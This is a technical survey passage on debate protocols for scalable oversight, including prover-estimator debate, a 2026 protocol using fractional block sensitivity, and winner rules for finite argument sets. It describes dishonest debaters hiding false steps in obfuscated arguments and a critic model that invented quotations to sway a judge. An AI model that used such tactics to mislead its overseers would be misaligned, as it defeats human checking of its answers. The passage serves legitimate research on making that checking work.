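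The main restriction of doubly-efficient debate is that a debater must be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. This rules out questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, which the 2018 protocol could settle in principle. When the question calls for a solution, such as a plan, the theorem also assumes that the honest Alice already has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work when they presented the protocol.

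A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), explains why this restriction matters for trained systems. A model may have learned shortcuts that are hard to explain. If its reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. With two levels of recursion, Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and she would explain only that one, which makes 2,000 steps in total. But Alice could fill her 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can evaluate, including a false one, and Bob would have to go through them all to find it.

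One idea in the post is to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she claims to have answered. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask a fresh copy of Alice to factor the product. He knows the factors, so he can check her answer. This doesn't work in general, because for some hard problems Bob has no way to make up a similar question with a known answer. Alice might also notice the difference between his test and the real question.

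### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to recursion but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, instead of picking one sub-claim to dispute. Alice then picks the sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and he wins.

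The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives his probabilities for them.
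3. The protocol draws truth values for the sub-claims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. If Alice said "too low", her reward is proportional to this result (one for true, zero for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she gets nothing.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the two repeat the second and third steps with it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

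Bob loses whatever Alice gains in these rounds. On average, she gains in the middle rounds only if Bob's probabilities contradict his earlier ones and she knows in which direction.

Suppose Alice claims again that the product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains it. To keep the example short, assume that the judge can check any one interval. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each is true with probability 0.9. This is consistent with his zero for the main claim. If Alice picks an interval at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her expected gain is zero. Her expected gain from saying "too high" is also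 zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about where the factor is.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of sub-claims because separate probabilities wouldn't be enough. If he treated the ten sub-claims as independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. That contradicts his probability of zero, and Alice could profit from the contradiction.

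### The stability assumption

The same tactic works against honest arguments. Suppose the number is prime and Alice knows it. Bob can still say that exactly one of her ten sub-claims is false, giving each a 0.1 chance of being the false one. He is then off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim, even though he is completely wrong about the main claim. With 100 sub-claims, he would be off by only 0.01 on each, and Alice would earn very little for catching him.

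The stability assumption limits this. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. If two of the eight, picked at random, are wrong, only six studies support the drug, which is not a majority. Each of the eight had a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100. The next section discusses ρ under the name fractional block sensitivity.

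Any decomposition into q sub-claims is stable with ρ = q, because the conclusion can't go wrong unless at least one sub-claim does. The stability assumption is useful only when ρ is much smaller than q. Rewards in the protocol grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that when an honest Alice catches Bob, she gains more than she lost earlier. Her guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is tiny when ρ is large. The assumption therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence much better than it suits mathematical proofs.

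If Alice can only find unstable arguments, she may lose even when she is right. Bob's side of the guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol errs toward rejecting correct answers. The original preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision instead uses the separate probability of each sub-claim.

### Why Bob's guarantee is weaker

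Bob's guarantee is only a Stackelberg guarantee because the proof fits his probabilities to a particular Alice. In the factoring example, 0.9 for each interval works against an Alice who knows nothing about where the factor is. An Alice who could rule out the first five intervals could pick one of them, claim that 0.9 is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. Bob would need different probabilities against her.

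The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Bob's probabilities may be right for numbers of a certain kind but far off for a particular one, and Alice can win an individual debate by luck. The theorem guarantees that for every Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. So a single verdict is weak evidence of who was right, but over many debates Alice earns more by answering correctly.

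The computation Bob needs grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per split. The second factor is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few. The protocol avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because Bob's strategy doesn't have to solve the sub-claims.

However, the proof shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. These corrections require the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. Training would therefore have to find the strategy some other way, which a 2025 safety case sketch, covered in a later section, treats as an exploration problem.

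The assumptions about Alice are also demanding. To show that she answers correctly when she leads and both sides play close to optimally, the proof requires that she can answer every sub-claim in a stable decomposition on almost all questions. With ρ = 4 and two levels, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers requires that she can do this on about 99.98% of questions.

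## A debate protocol claimed to make honesty dominant

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol that gives Bob a much simpler job than prover-estimator debate does. He works out which of Alice's sub-claims her conclusion depends on most, then checks one of them at random. He doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false or adapt to a particular Alice. The protocol suits the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate.

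Li and colleagues claim that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, but their proofs support a narrower claim about dominance. They prove that the protocol works on each question, not only on average. They also prove that no other protocol can check such arguments with far fewer human judgements if the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them.

### The rules

Before the debate, the designer fixes the number of levels d, a limit ρ on how sensitive Alice's arguments may be, and a rule for drawing a conclusion from sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the papers support it". Alice then answers the main question yes or no. Each level has three steps.

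1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, the same calculation gives Bob a weight for each sub-claim. He draws one sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

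After d levels, a person judges the one sub-claim that is left, and Alice wins if her answer agrees with that judgement.

The agreed rule can also reject a way of splitting a claim if people couldn't easily verify that the sub-claims settle the claim. Alice loses if she proposes such a split, so there are some correct arguments she can't use.

In the new protocol, neither debater writes anything meant to persuade. Bob can only object that an argument is too sensitive or choose a sub-claim. This removes a problem Kenton and colleagues ran into when they weakened their judge. The critic learned to invent quotations and put its accusations in capital letters, which easily swayed the judge.

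### Fractional block sensitivity

We write Alice's answers as a list of ones (true) and zeros (false). A *block* is any set of sub-claims, and it is *sensitive* if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of her answers is the solution to a linear program, a problem of making a weighted sum as large or as small as possible subject to linear inequalities. We can write this linear program in two ways.

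- **Primal:** Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B ≥ 0, so that for every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Make the total weight as large as possible.
- **Dual:** Give each sub-claim i a weight t_i ≥ 0, so that the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Make the total weight as small as possible.

The two totals are equal by a standard theorem about linear programs. Their common value is the fractional block sensitivity, called "sensitivity" in this section. If the sensitivity is 4, the decomposition is 4-stable in the sense used for prover-estimator debate.

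The two forms describe a game of hide-and-seek. Alice hides errors in a sensitive block, and Bob checks one sub-claim. If the sensitivity is 4, dividing the primal weights by 4 gives the probabilities with which Alice should choose each block. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most 1/4. Dividing the dual weights by 4 gives the probabilities with which Bob should check each sub-claim, and he then hits every sensitive block with probability at least 1/4. Neither side can do better against an opponent who plays this way.

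The measure comes from query complexity, which studies how much of an input one must read to know the value of a function. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits Tal with introducing it in 2013. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan independently studied the same measure in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

### The majority example

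Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and she marks 66 of them as supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are wrong. In Bob's calculation, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have no weight, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. A random draw from the 66 picks a wrong entry with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4.

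If she marks only 50 papers as supportive, one wrong entry is enough to overturn the majority. Each of the 50 then needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50. The table shows the cases in between.

| Papers Alice marks as supportive | Fewest wrong entries if her claim is false | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of drawing a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
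| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | at least 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

With a limit of 4, Alice has to mark at least 66 papers as supportive. A lower limit requires a clearer majority and fewer checks.

To be certain that a majority supports the conclusion, someone would have to confirm 50 papers. This number is called the certificate complexity, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the fractional measure never exceeds it. Here the fractional measure is about thirteen times smaller because Bob needs only a reasonable chance of finding an error.

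The agreed rule might instead say that a claim is true only if all n of its sub-claims are. If Alice says they are all true, every sub-claim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is n, as with the chain of 100 steps in the previous section. But she might say the claim is false because one particular sub-claim is false. Bob then only has to check that one, so the sensitivity is 1 and a counterexample is much easier to defend than a long proof.

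### Why Bob catches wrong answers

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice gives the wrong answer to the main question, she loses a run of the debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. They prove this by tracing her error down through the levels.

1. Assume that her answer to the current claim is wrong and that she passes both checks at this level. If she fails one, she has already lost.
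2. At least one of her answers to the sub-claims must be wrong, because the agreed rule would otherwise have given the right conclusion.
3. Take the block of all her wrong answers at this level. Reversing them gives the true answers, which lead to the opposite conclusion. So this block is sensitive.
4. The dual weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim from this block with probability at least 1/ρ.
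5. If he does, the debate moves to a sub-claim that Alice has answered wrongly, and the argument starts again one level down.

After d levels, there is at least a 1/ρ^d chance that she answered the last sub-claim wrongly and the human judges against her.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this chance is 1/64 per run. The judge can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. A wrong answer survives 293 runs with probability at most (63/64)^293, which is just under 1%. If each split has 99 sub-claims, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom, and the judge needs human judgements on only 293 of them. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but Alice would have to write out the whole argument.

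The saving depends on ρ being much smaller than the number of sub-claims, which is not the case in the ten-round obfuscated argument from the previous section. Each split there has a sensitivity of 2, so Alice passes the check at ρ = 2, and the guaranteed chance of catching her is no better than with blind guessing. Raising that chance to 99% would take 4,714 runs, so it would be less work to check all 1,024 sub-claims at the bottom of the argument.

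### What an honest Alice needs

Completeness requires that the claim can be split, level by level, so that Alice can find each split in reasonable time, she can answer every sub-claim correctly, and the sensitivity of her correct answers never exceeds ρ. If these conditions hold, she passes every check and agrees with every human judgement, so she wins every run, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

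Alice must answer every sub-claim correctly because losing a single run loses her the debate. Suppose a debate has one level and a limit of 4, and 17 runs catch a wrong main answer with probability above 99%. Alice marks 69 of the 99 papers as supportive, but she has misread three of them and the right number is 66. Her conclusion is still correct, but Bob draws one of the three with probability 3/69 in each run. Over 17 runs, she loses about 53% of the time.

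The proof also assumes that the sensitivity check gives the correct result. If the judge accepted Bob's objections without proof, a dishonest Bob could object to every argument and always win. Bob should have to prove his objection, and he can do so using the primal form. He lists sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ, and the judge checks that each block would overturn the conclusion and that no sub-claim carries a weight above 1. A list of at most q blocks is always enough, by the theory of linear programs.

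Finding those weights may be hard, because 99 sub-claims give 2^99 − 1 possible blocks. A majority vote treats all papers alike, so a simple formula gives the weights, but other rules may have no such formula. Li and colleagues describe Bob's strategy as efficiently computable but don't bound the time he needs to solve the linear program.

### How many human judgements any protocol needs

Li and colleagues also show that the number of runs can't be much smaller. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the checker may ask for at most m human judgements. Even if the checker sees the whole argument, can talk to Alice and has help from an honest Bob, there is another possible set of human judgements that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

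This follows from the hide-and-seek game. However the checker spreads its questions over the bottom of the argument, some sensitive block receives at most a 1/ρ^d share of them on average. Reversing people's answers throughout that block would reverse the truth value of the main claim, but a checker who never asks about the block can't tell the difference. To be right at least 99% of the time in both cases, the checker needs m to be at least 0.98ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 63 judgements, compared with the protocol's 293.

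The bound relies on sensitivities multiplying from one level to the next, which depends on the fractional weights. Block sensitivity, an older measure that counts only blocks that don't overlap, can grow faster than multiplication would suggest. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a function of six variables whose block sensitivity is 4. When copies of the function are nested, its block sensitivity grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level, which earlier papers had wrongly assumed to be 4.

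The lower bound holds for a fixed argument, so a different argument for the same conclusion might need fewer human judgements. The bound also requires the questions at the bottom of the argument to be different from one another. If a hundred sub-claims all reduced to the same question, one human judgement would settle them.

The most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, meaning that one can learn what people would say only by asking them. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how much this matters. If the answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a fairly simple kind of formula, a verifier can check a long computation with a single query, provided that a cheating party has limited computing power. The result is meant for databases as much as for people. Li and colleagues doubt that such methods would carry over to human judgement, because using them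 would almost require reading the code that produces that judgement.

### Is honesty dominant for Alice?

Li and colleagues infer dominance from completeness and soundness without formally defining payoffs or dominance. The lemma on guaranteed values can supply the missing step if we count a win as one and a loss as zero.

The inference works for Alice when the three conditions hold. Her honest strategy wins every run against every Bob, so no alternative can do better, and she doesn't need repetition. Her honest strategy is only weakly dominant, because a lie also wins against a Bob who checks the wrong papers.

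Honesty can be Alice's worst choice when the conditions fail. Suppose that 60 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, the limit is 4, and she has no better way to argue for it. The conclusion is true, but an honest list has a sensitivity of about 5.5, so she loses every time. If she falsely adds six papers, for a total of 66, she passes the check and Bob has a 1/11 chance of drawing one of the six. She then wins about 91% of single runs and about 20% of debates decided by 17 runs. The theorem on catching wrong answers doesn't apply, because her main answer is right.

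Raising the limit to 6 would let this honest Alice win, though the judge would then need 26 runs instead of 17. The same incentive would remain for conclusions with 50 to 58 supporting papers.

### Is random checking dominant for Bob?

In a single run, Bob's random draw is far from dominant, as it was with the list of eight papers. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, his chance of winning could be as much as 63/64 lower than with the best reply, because a Bob who could recognise Alice's false sub-claims would pick one at every level and win every time.

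Repetition again solves this problem when Alice gives a wrong main answer. If the judge doesn't err, no other strategy can then gain Bob more than one percentage point over 293 runs.

Bob's prescribed strategy can still fail when Alice's main answer is right but one of her sub-claims is wrong. Suppose there are three papers, all supportive, and Alice says that only the first two are. The majority supports the conclusion either way. Reversing her answer on either of the first two papers would overturn her conclusion, but reversing it on the third would not, so Bob's weights are 1, 1 and 0. He never checks the third paper, where her error is, and loses every run however often they repeat the debate. If he knew about the error, he would pick the third paper and win. So even with repetition, the prescribed strategy is not ε-dominant against every Alice for any useful ε.

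The main answer is still correct despite this gap. Whether the gap affects behaviour depends on who makes the draw. A computer could carry out Bob's instructions, since they don't require knowing whether the sub-claims are true. Bob would then have no choices left, and his dominant strategy would be trivial. If a trained Bob makes his own choices and can spot some errors, his reward gives him an incentive to depart from the prescribed draw and target the errors he can see. He then catches more wrong answers, but he also defeats some Alices whose main answer is right.

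If a computer can play Bob, the protocol may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and they design checks for a single system. These checks work when the conclusion would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the answers. In the majority example, up to 16 of the 99 answers could be wrong without changing it. A spot check equally likely to land on any of the 99 papers would hit one of 17 errors with probability 17/99, or 17%. Bob's weights raise that to 26% by leaving out the 33 papers that can't help him. However, Chen and colleagues' method needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split a claim as the debate goes on.

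Soundness still holds in its strong form, since Bob has one method that works against every wrong main answer. A designer who cares only about the main answer needs nothing more from Bob. The proofs only partly establish the further property of dominance for both debaters.

### Is it easier to train?

Li and colleagues claim that dominant strategies make training more stable, but they neither report nor cite any experiment to support this. Nobody appears to have published a test of this protocol since.

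One reason to expect the protocol to help is that Bob's prescribed strategy doesn't change as Alice learns, so a designer can simply program it. Alice then trains against a fixed opponent, and the two can't fall into a cycle.

However, the reward for honesty may be very small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice wins every run, but one who gives a wrong answer and hides her errors well may win as many as 63 out of 64. Random variation in training could easily obscure this difference of less than two percentage points. Rewarding her for the result of 293 runs instead would make the difference at least 99 points, but each reward would then require up to 293 human judgements.

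Lechner and colleagues, in their theory of learning through debate, identified a problem that arises if Bob has to learn his part. Suppose we train Bob, the attacking debater, to do as well as possible against the toughest opponent. That opponent is honest and always wins, so every attacking strategy gets the same score, even always conceding. In their example, Alice chooses one of two answers and one of two pieces of evidence to support it. One piece forces the right verdict, while the other leaves the verdict up to Bob. A quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak evidence. If Bob always concedes, she then keeps winning and never changes her answer.

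Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring Bob by *regret*, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. In the same example, debaters who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the training lasts. The example is harder than the setting of Li and colleagues because the debaters don't know how the judge decides. But Li and colleagues' protocol has the same problem whenever Bob trains against a fully honest Alice.

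The closest experimental evidence is the study by Kenton and colleagues, who include one of the designers of the new protocol. They found no clear cycling in a simpler form of debate that doesn't split claims and has no proof of dominance. But they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players. Their results suggest that careful tuning can stabilize debate training without dominance, but don't show whether dominance would make the tuning unnecessary.

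Players can also reach an equilibrium without a dominant strategy. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents regret-minimising methods for games with too many possible moves to list, such as debates in ordinary language. When both players minimise regret in a zero-sum game, their average play over training approaches an equilibrium, but the latest version of each debater may still cycle between strategies. A strictly dominant strategy would avoid this problem, but honesty is only weakly dominant for Alice here, so she can still drift into lying when Bob fails to punish it.

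## Rules for picking a winner from a finite list of arguments

In the protocols covered so far, a debater can lie, and the opponent has to expose the lie. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debates in which lying doesn't help, because the judge checks every argument a debater submits. Picking the right winner is still hard because the judge has time for only a few arguments, and even the side that is wrong usually has a few good ones.

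In the running example, a politician (the judge) wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists, Alice and Bob, know every past case and want the judge to reach opposite answers. The judge believes there were 40 such rises, of which 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but doesn't know who has the 32. There is time to check eight cases, so the judge asks each economist for four. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their own side loses at once. Both can easily find four good cases, so the judge learns nothing when they do.

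The judge can still learn something by announcing a preference unrelated to the question, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have four of those, so the rule tests how many cases each side has to choose from.

### Scenarios, winner rules and error

A *scenario* specifies which arguments each side can truthfully make and which side should win. The judge knows the finite list of possible scenarios and the probability of each, but not which one is real. Before the debate, the judge publishes a winner rule, which gives Alice's chance of winning for every pair of arguments, and commits to following it. Alice and Bob then each submit one argument or say nothing, both moving at the same time. In the example, a single "argument" is a list of four cases. The next section covers whether finite lists are a fair model of written debate.

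Once the rule and the scenario are fixed, the debate is a zero-sum game with a value. In the version used here, a coin toss decides which debater is on the right side, and both debaters know the result. The rule's *error* is the probability that the wrong side wins when both play optimally, averaged over the scenarios and the coin toss. A more general definition weights each mistake by how bad it is for the judge.

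Heckett and Conitzer analyse a *common knowledge* case, in which each debater knows every argument the other could make, and a *private information* case, in which each debater knows only their own arguments and the probabilities.

### A public ranking

Suppose from here on that Alice has the 32 cases. She can form 35,960 different lists of four, and Bob can form 70 from his eight.

The judge publishes a single random ranking of every list that either economist could conceivably submit, and whoever submits the higher-ranked list wins. Alice should submit the highest-ranked list she has. Any list of Bob's that loses to one of her other lists also loses to this one, so she can't gain by switching. This is a dominant strategy, so she no longer has to guess what Bob will choose, what his options are or whether he is rational. If Bob has cases that Alice has never heard of, they might change who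 wins but not which list is her best.

The winner is whoever holds the highest-ranked of the 36,030 available lists. In a random ranking, each list is equally likely to be at the top, and 70 of them belong to Bob, so he wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.19%. This matches Heckett and Conitzer's theorem for private information, where the average error over random rankings is the number of arguments available to the side that should lose, divided by the total. Since this is an average, at least one fixed ranking does as well or better. A judge who draws the ranking at random after the facts are settled has a 0.19% chance of error and doesn't need the right probabilities for the scenarios.

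Most of this accuracy comes from asking for lists instead of single cases, as we can see by applying the same formula to shorter lists.

| Cases each side must cite | Lists Alice can form | Lists Bob can form | Bob's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |

Alice has only four times as many cases as Bob, but about 514 times as many lists of four. The example is somewhat artificial, because a judge with time for one more check wouldn't need a debate. The judge could ask one economist for nine good cases, which only the economist with 32 can supply.

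### Random highlighting

A different rule does better under common knowledge. Each economist could submit any of roughly 65 million lists of four, and the judge *highlights* each list with a small probability, here about 0.45%. A highlighted list beats one that isn't highlighted. If neither list is highlighted, a coin toss decides. For every pair of highlighted lists, one from each economist, the judge tosses a coin in advance and publishes the winner.

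On average, Alice has about 162 highlighted lists and Bob has 0.3. About 73% of the time, Bob has none, and any of Alice's wins. If he has one, each of hers beats it with probability 1/2, so at least one almost certainly does. If he has two, she needs a single list that beats both, and each of hers does with probability 1/4. In general, if Bob has y highlighted lists and Alice has x, the probability that none of hers beats all of his is (1 − 2^−y)^x. With 162 lists, this is only about 0.6% when Bob has five, and he has at least five in fewer than one in 50,000 draws.

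Heckett and Conitzer prove that the error in this example is at most 0.0035%, about 55 times lower than with the ranking. Averaging the formula above over the possible numbers of highlighted lists gives a much tighter bound of about 0.00002%.

Alice's winning list beats everything Bob could submit, so she doesn't need to guess what he will choose or whether he is rational. By the lemma on guaranteed values, submitting it is a dominant strategy in that scenario. But to find it, she has to know which lists Bob has. If neither economist knew the other's cases, Bob would still have a highlighted list about 27% of the time. In those debates the verdict would be close to a coin toss, so he would win about 14% of all debates. The ranking would keep his share at 0.19%.

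### Error rates in general

Let m be the smallest number of arguments the rightful winner might have, n the largest number the rightful loser might have, and r the ratio m/n. A random ranking picks the wrong winner with probability at most 1/(r + 1), so a tenfold increase in r cuts the bound roughly tenfold. With highlighting, the error probability eventually falls faster than any fixed power of 1/r.

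No rule can match that rate for every game with private information. Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which every rule has an error of at least n/2m. The player who should win always has all m arguments, and her opponent has a random n of them, so she learns nothing about his arguments from her own. He can choose an argument as he would if he too had all m, and submit it if he has it. He has it with probability n/m, and he would win an even contest half the time, so he can win with probability at least n/2m.

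A related example shows that extra arguments can even hurt the side that has them. There are three equally likely scenarios, and the arguments are rock, paper and scissors. If the rightful loser has one of them and the rightful winner has only the one that beats it, the usual rules of the game never err. If the rightful winner instead has all three, she can't tell which one beats her opponent's, and no rule can bring the error below 1/6, which is n/2m with n = 1 and m = 3. Under common knowledge, extra arguments never hurt a debater, because she can see what she has to beat.

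### What a dominant strategy costs

With private information, requiring a dominant strategy increases the worst-case error only modestly. A random ranking has an error of at most n/(m + n), which is less than twice n/2m, so no other rule can improve the worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of two.

In the game used to prove the lower bound, the right ranking adds no extra error. It puts one of Alice's arguments first and one of Bob's second. When Alice should win, she has every argument, so she submits the top one and wins. When Bob should win, Alice has the top argument with probability n/m and wins wrongly. Otherwise, Bob wins with the second. The average error over the two cases is exactly n/2m.

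Under common knowledge, the loss can be greater. One of Heckett and Conitzer's examples adds a fourth argument, here called the joker, to rock, paper and scissors. In 90% of cases, each side has a single argument, and the rightful winner's beats the loser's under the usual rules. In the other 10%, the rightful winner has rock, paper and scissors, and the loser has those three plus the joker.

A rule that keeps the usual cycle and makes the joker tie with the other three errs 5% of the time. It never errs in the first 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the debater who should lose can play the joker and win half the time. The debater who should win can keep him from winning more than half the time only by randomising, because if she always chose rock, he would choose paper and win.

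In this example, any rule that gives the debaters an equilibrium without randomising errs at least 10% of the time. As Izmalkov pointed out, a player with a dominant strategy never needs to randomise. A rule that gives both debaters dominant strategies therefore has such an equilibrium, so requiring dominant strategies at least doubles the error.

The economists' example doesn't give a comparable measure of how much is lost by requiring dominant strategies. The figures of 0.19% and 0.0035% are for two particular constructions, and Heckett and Conitzer don't show that a ranking is the best rule with dominant strategies when the debaters know each other's options.

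A *perfect* rule makes no errors. Under common knowledge, it gives the rightful winner in every scenario an argument that beats anything the loser can submit, so she has a dominant strategy. But deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so although a designer can check a proposed rule quickly, no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

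The proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every condition on a list holds, such as "x is true or y is false". For each variable, there is a scenario that Alice should win, in which she argues for one of the variable's two values. For each condition, there is a scenario that Bob should win, in which he names a variable that makes the condition hold. A rule can pick the right winner in every scenario only if the values it favours solve the puzzle.

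This difficulty matters less when the rightful winner has far more arguments than the loser. The designer can then draw a ranking or a set of highlights at random and expect a low error without searching. When the two sides have similar numbers of arguments, neither method helps much, and the designer still has to do the hard search.

### Speaking in turn

In all these rules, the debaters submit their arguments at the same time. A designer can also spare one debater from guessing by letting them hear the other first. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) compares the possible orders in a model small enough to solve by hand.

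A question has five aspects, numbered 1 to 5. Each favours either Alice or Bob, which gives 32 possible states, and the side favoured by at least three aspects should win. Both debaters know the state, but the judge doesn't. A debater can only reveal an aspect that favours their own side, and the judge hears two arguments in total. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that produce the fewest mistakes, counting a state in which the wrong side wins half the time as half a mistake.

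| Form of debate | Fewest mistakes in 32 states | Share if all states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives both arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
| Each gives one, at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| Alice gives one, then Bob replies | 3 | 9.4% |

If only Alice speaks, the obvious rule, which lets her win with any two arguments, produces ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two aspects favour her. The best rule requires both of her arguments to come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5. If three or more aspects favour her, at least two must be in the same group, so she always wins when she should, and she wins wrongly in only four states.

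When Alice and Bob speak at once, one of the best rules arranges the five aspects in a circle. Bob wins if his aspect is next to Alice's, and otherwise she wins. Suppose aspects 1 and 2 favour Alice and the other three favour Bob, so he should win. He needs to argue 5 if she argues 1, and 3 if she argues 2. He knows her options but has to guess which she will pick, as in matching pennies, so he wins only half the time. The rightful winner has to guess like this in ten states, which add up to five mistakes.

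If Bob speaks second, he sees Alice's choice and no longer has to guess it, so a dominant strategy for him is to give a winning reply whenever he has one.

However, hearing Alice first helps Bob just as much when he should lose. If we keep the circle rule and let him reply, he wins all five states in which he should win but previously had to guess. He also wins the five in which Alice should win and previously did half the time. There are still five mistakes, all in his favour. To get down to three, the judge also has to change which replies count. One of the best rules is the following.

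| Alice's argument | Replies that win for Bob | Replies that lose for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Aspect 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Aspect 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Aspect 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Aspect 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour Alice. She argues 2, and Bob can't reply with 3 or 5, so she rightly wins. If aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour her, Bob has a winning reply to each, and she wrongly loses. The other two mistakes are that she wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour her.

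When Alice has an argument Bob can't answer, she can win with it without predicting his reply. She needs to know his options, and here she always does, because every aspect that doesn't favour her favours him. When she has no such argument, she loses to a competent Bob, and her best choice depends on which mistakes he might make. So under this rule Bob has a dominant strategy in every state, but Alice has one only in some.

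Letting Alice give both arguments removes her opponent, so she has nobody to guess about. This rule makes one more mistake than the best debate in turns and one fewer than the best simultaneous debate. A public ranking would also give both debaters dominant strategies, but it does worse here because neither side has far more arguments than the other in the states that are hard to judge. In a later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein consider rules that refer only to an aspect's place in a common order, and the best of these makes ten mistakes. If the judge instead gives Alice's and Bob's arguments separate places in the ranking, as Heckett and Conitzer do, the minimum is seven. One such ranking starts with Alice's aspect 1, followed by Bob's aspects 2 and 3, then Alice's aspects 4 and 5.

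These numbers depend on the restriction that a debater may only reveal favourable aspects, which the judge can verify. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the judge makes no mistakes under a different format. Alice names three aspects that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he proves that one of them favours him. If three aspects do favour her, she names them and wins. Otherwise, at least one of her claims is false, and Bob knows which. The judge verifies at most one aspect, and whichever side is right has a strategy that always wins. This format resembles the recursive protocols more than an exchange of arguments. It works because Bob knows which claim is false, knowledge he lacks when an argument is obfuscated.

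### Why a reply's force depends on what it answers

Under the rule in the table, the strength of an argument depends on the argument it answers, even though all five aspects carry the same weight. Alice wins if she argues 1 and Bob replies with 3, and she also wins if she argues 3 and he replies with 1, so neither argument is an adequate reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with only three mistakes has a pair of arguments like this.

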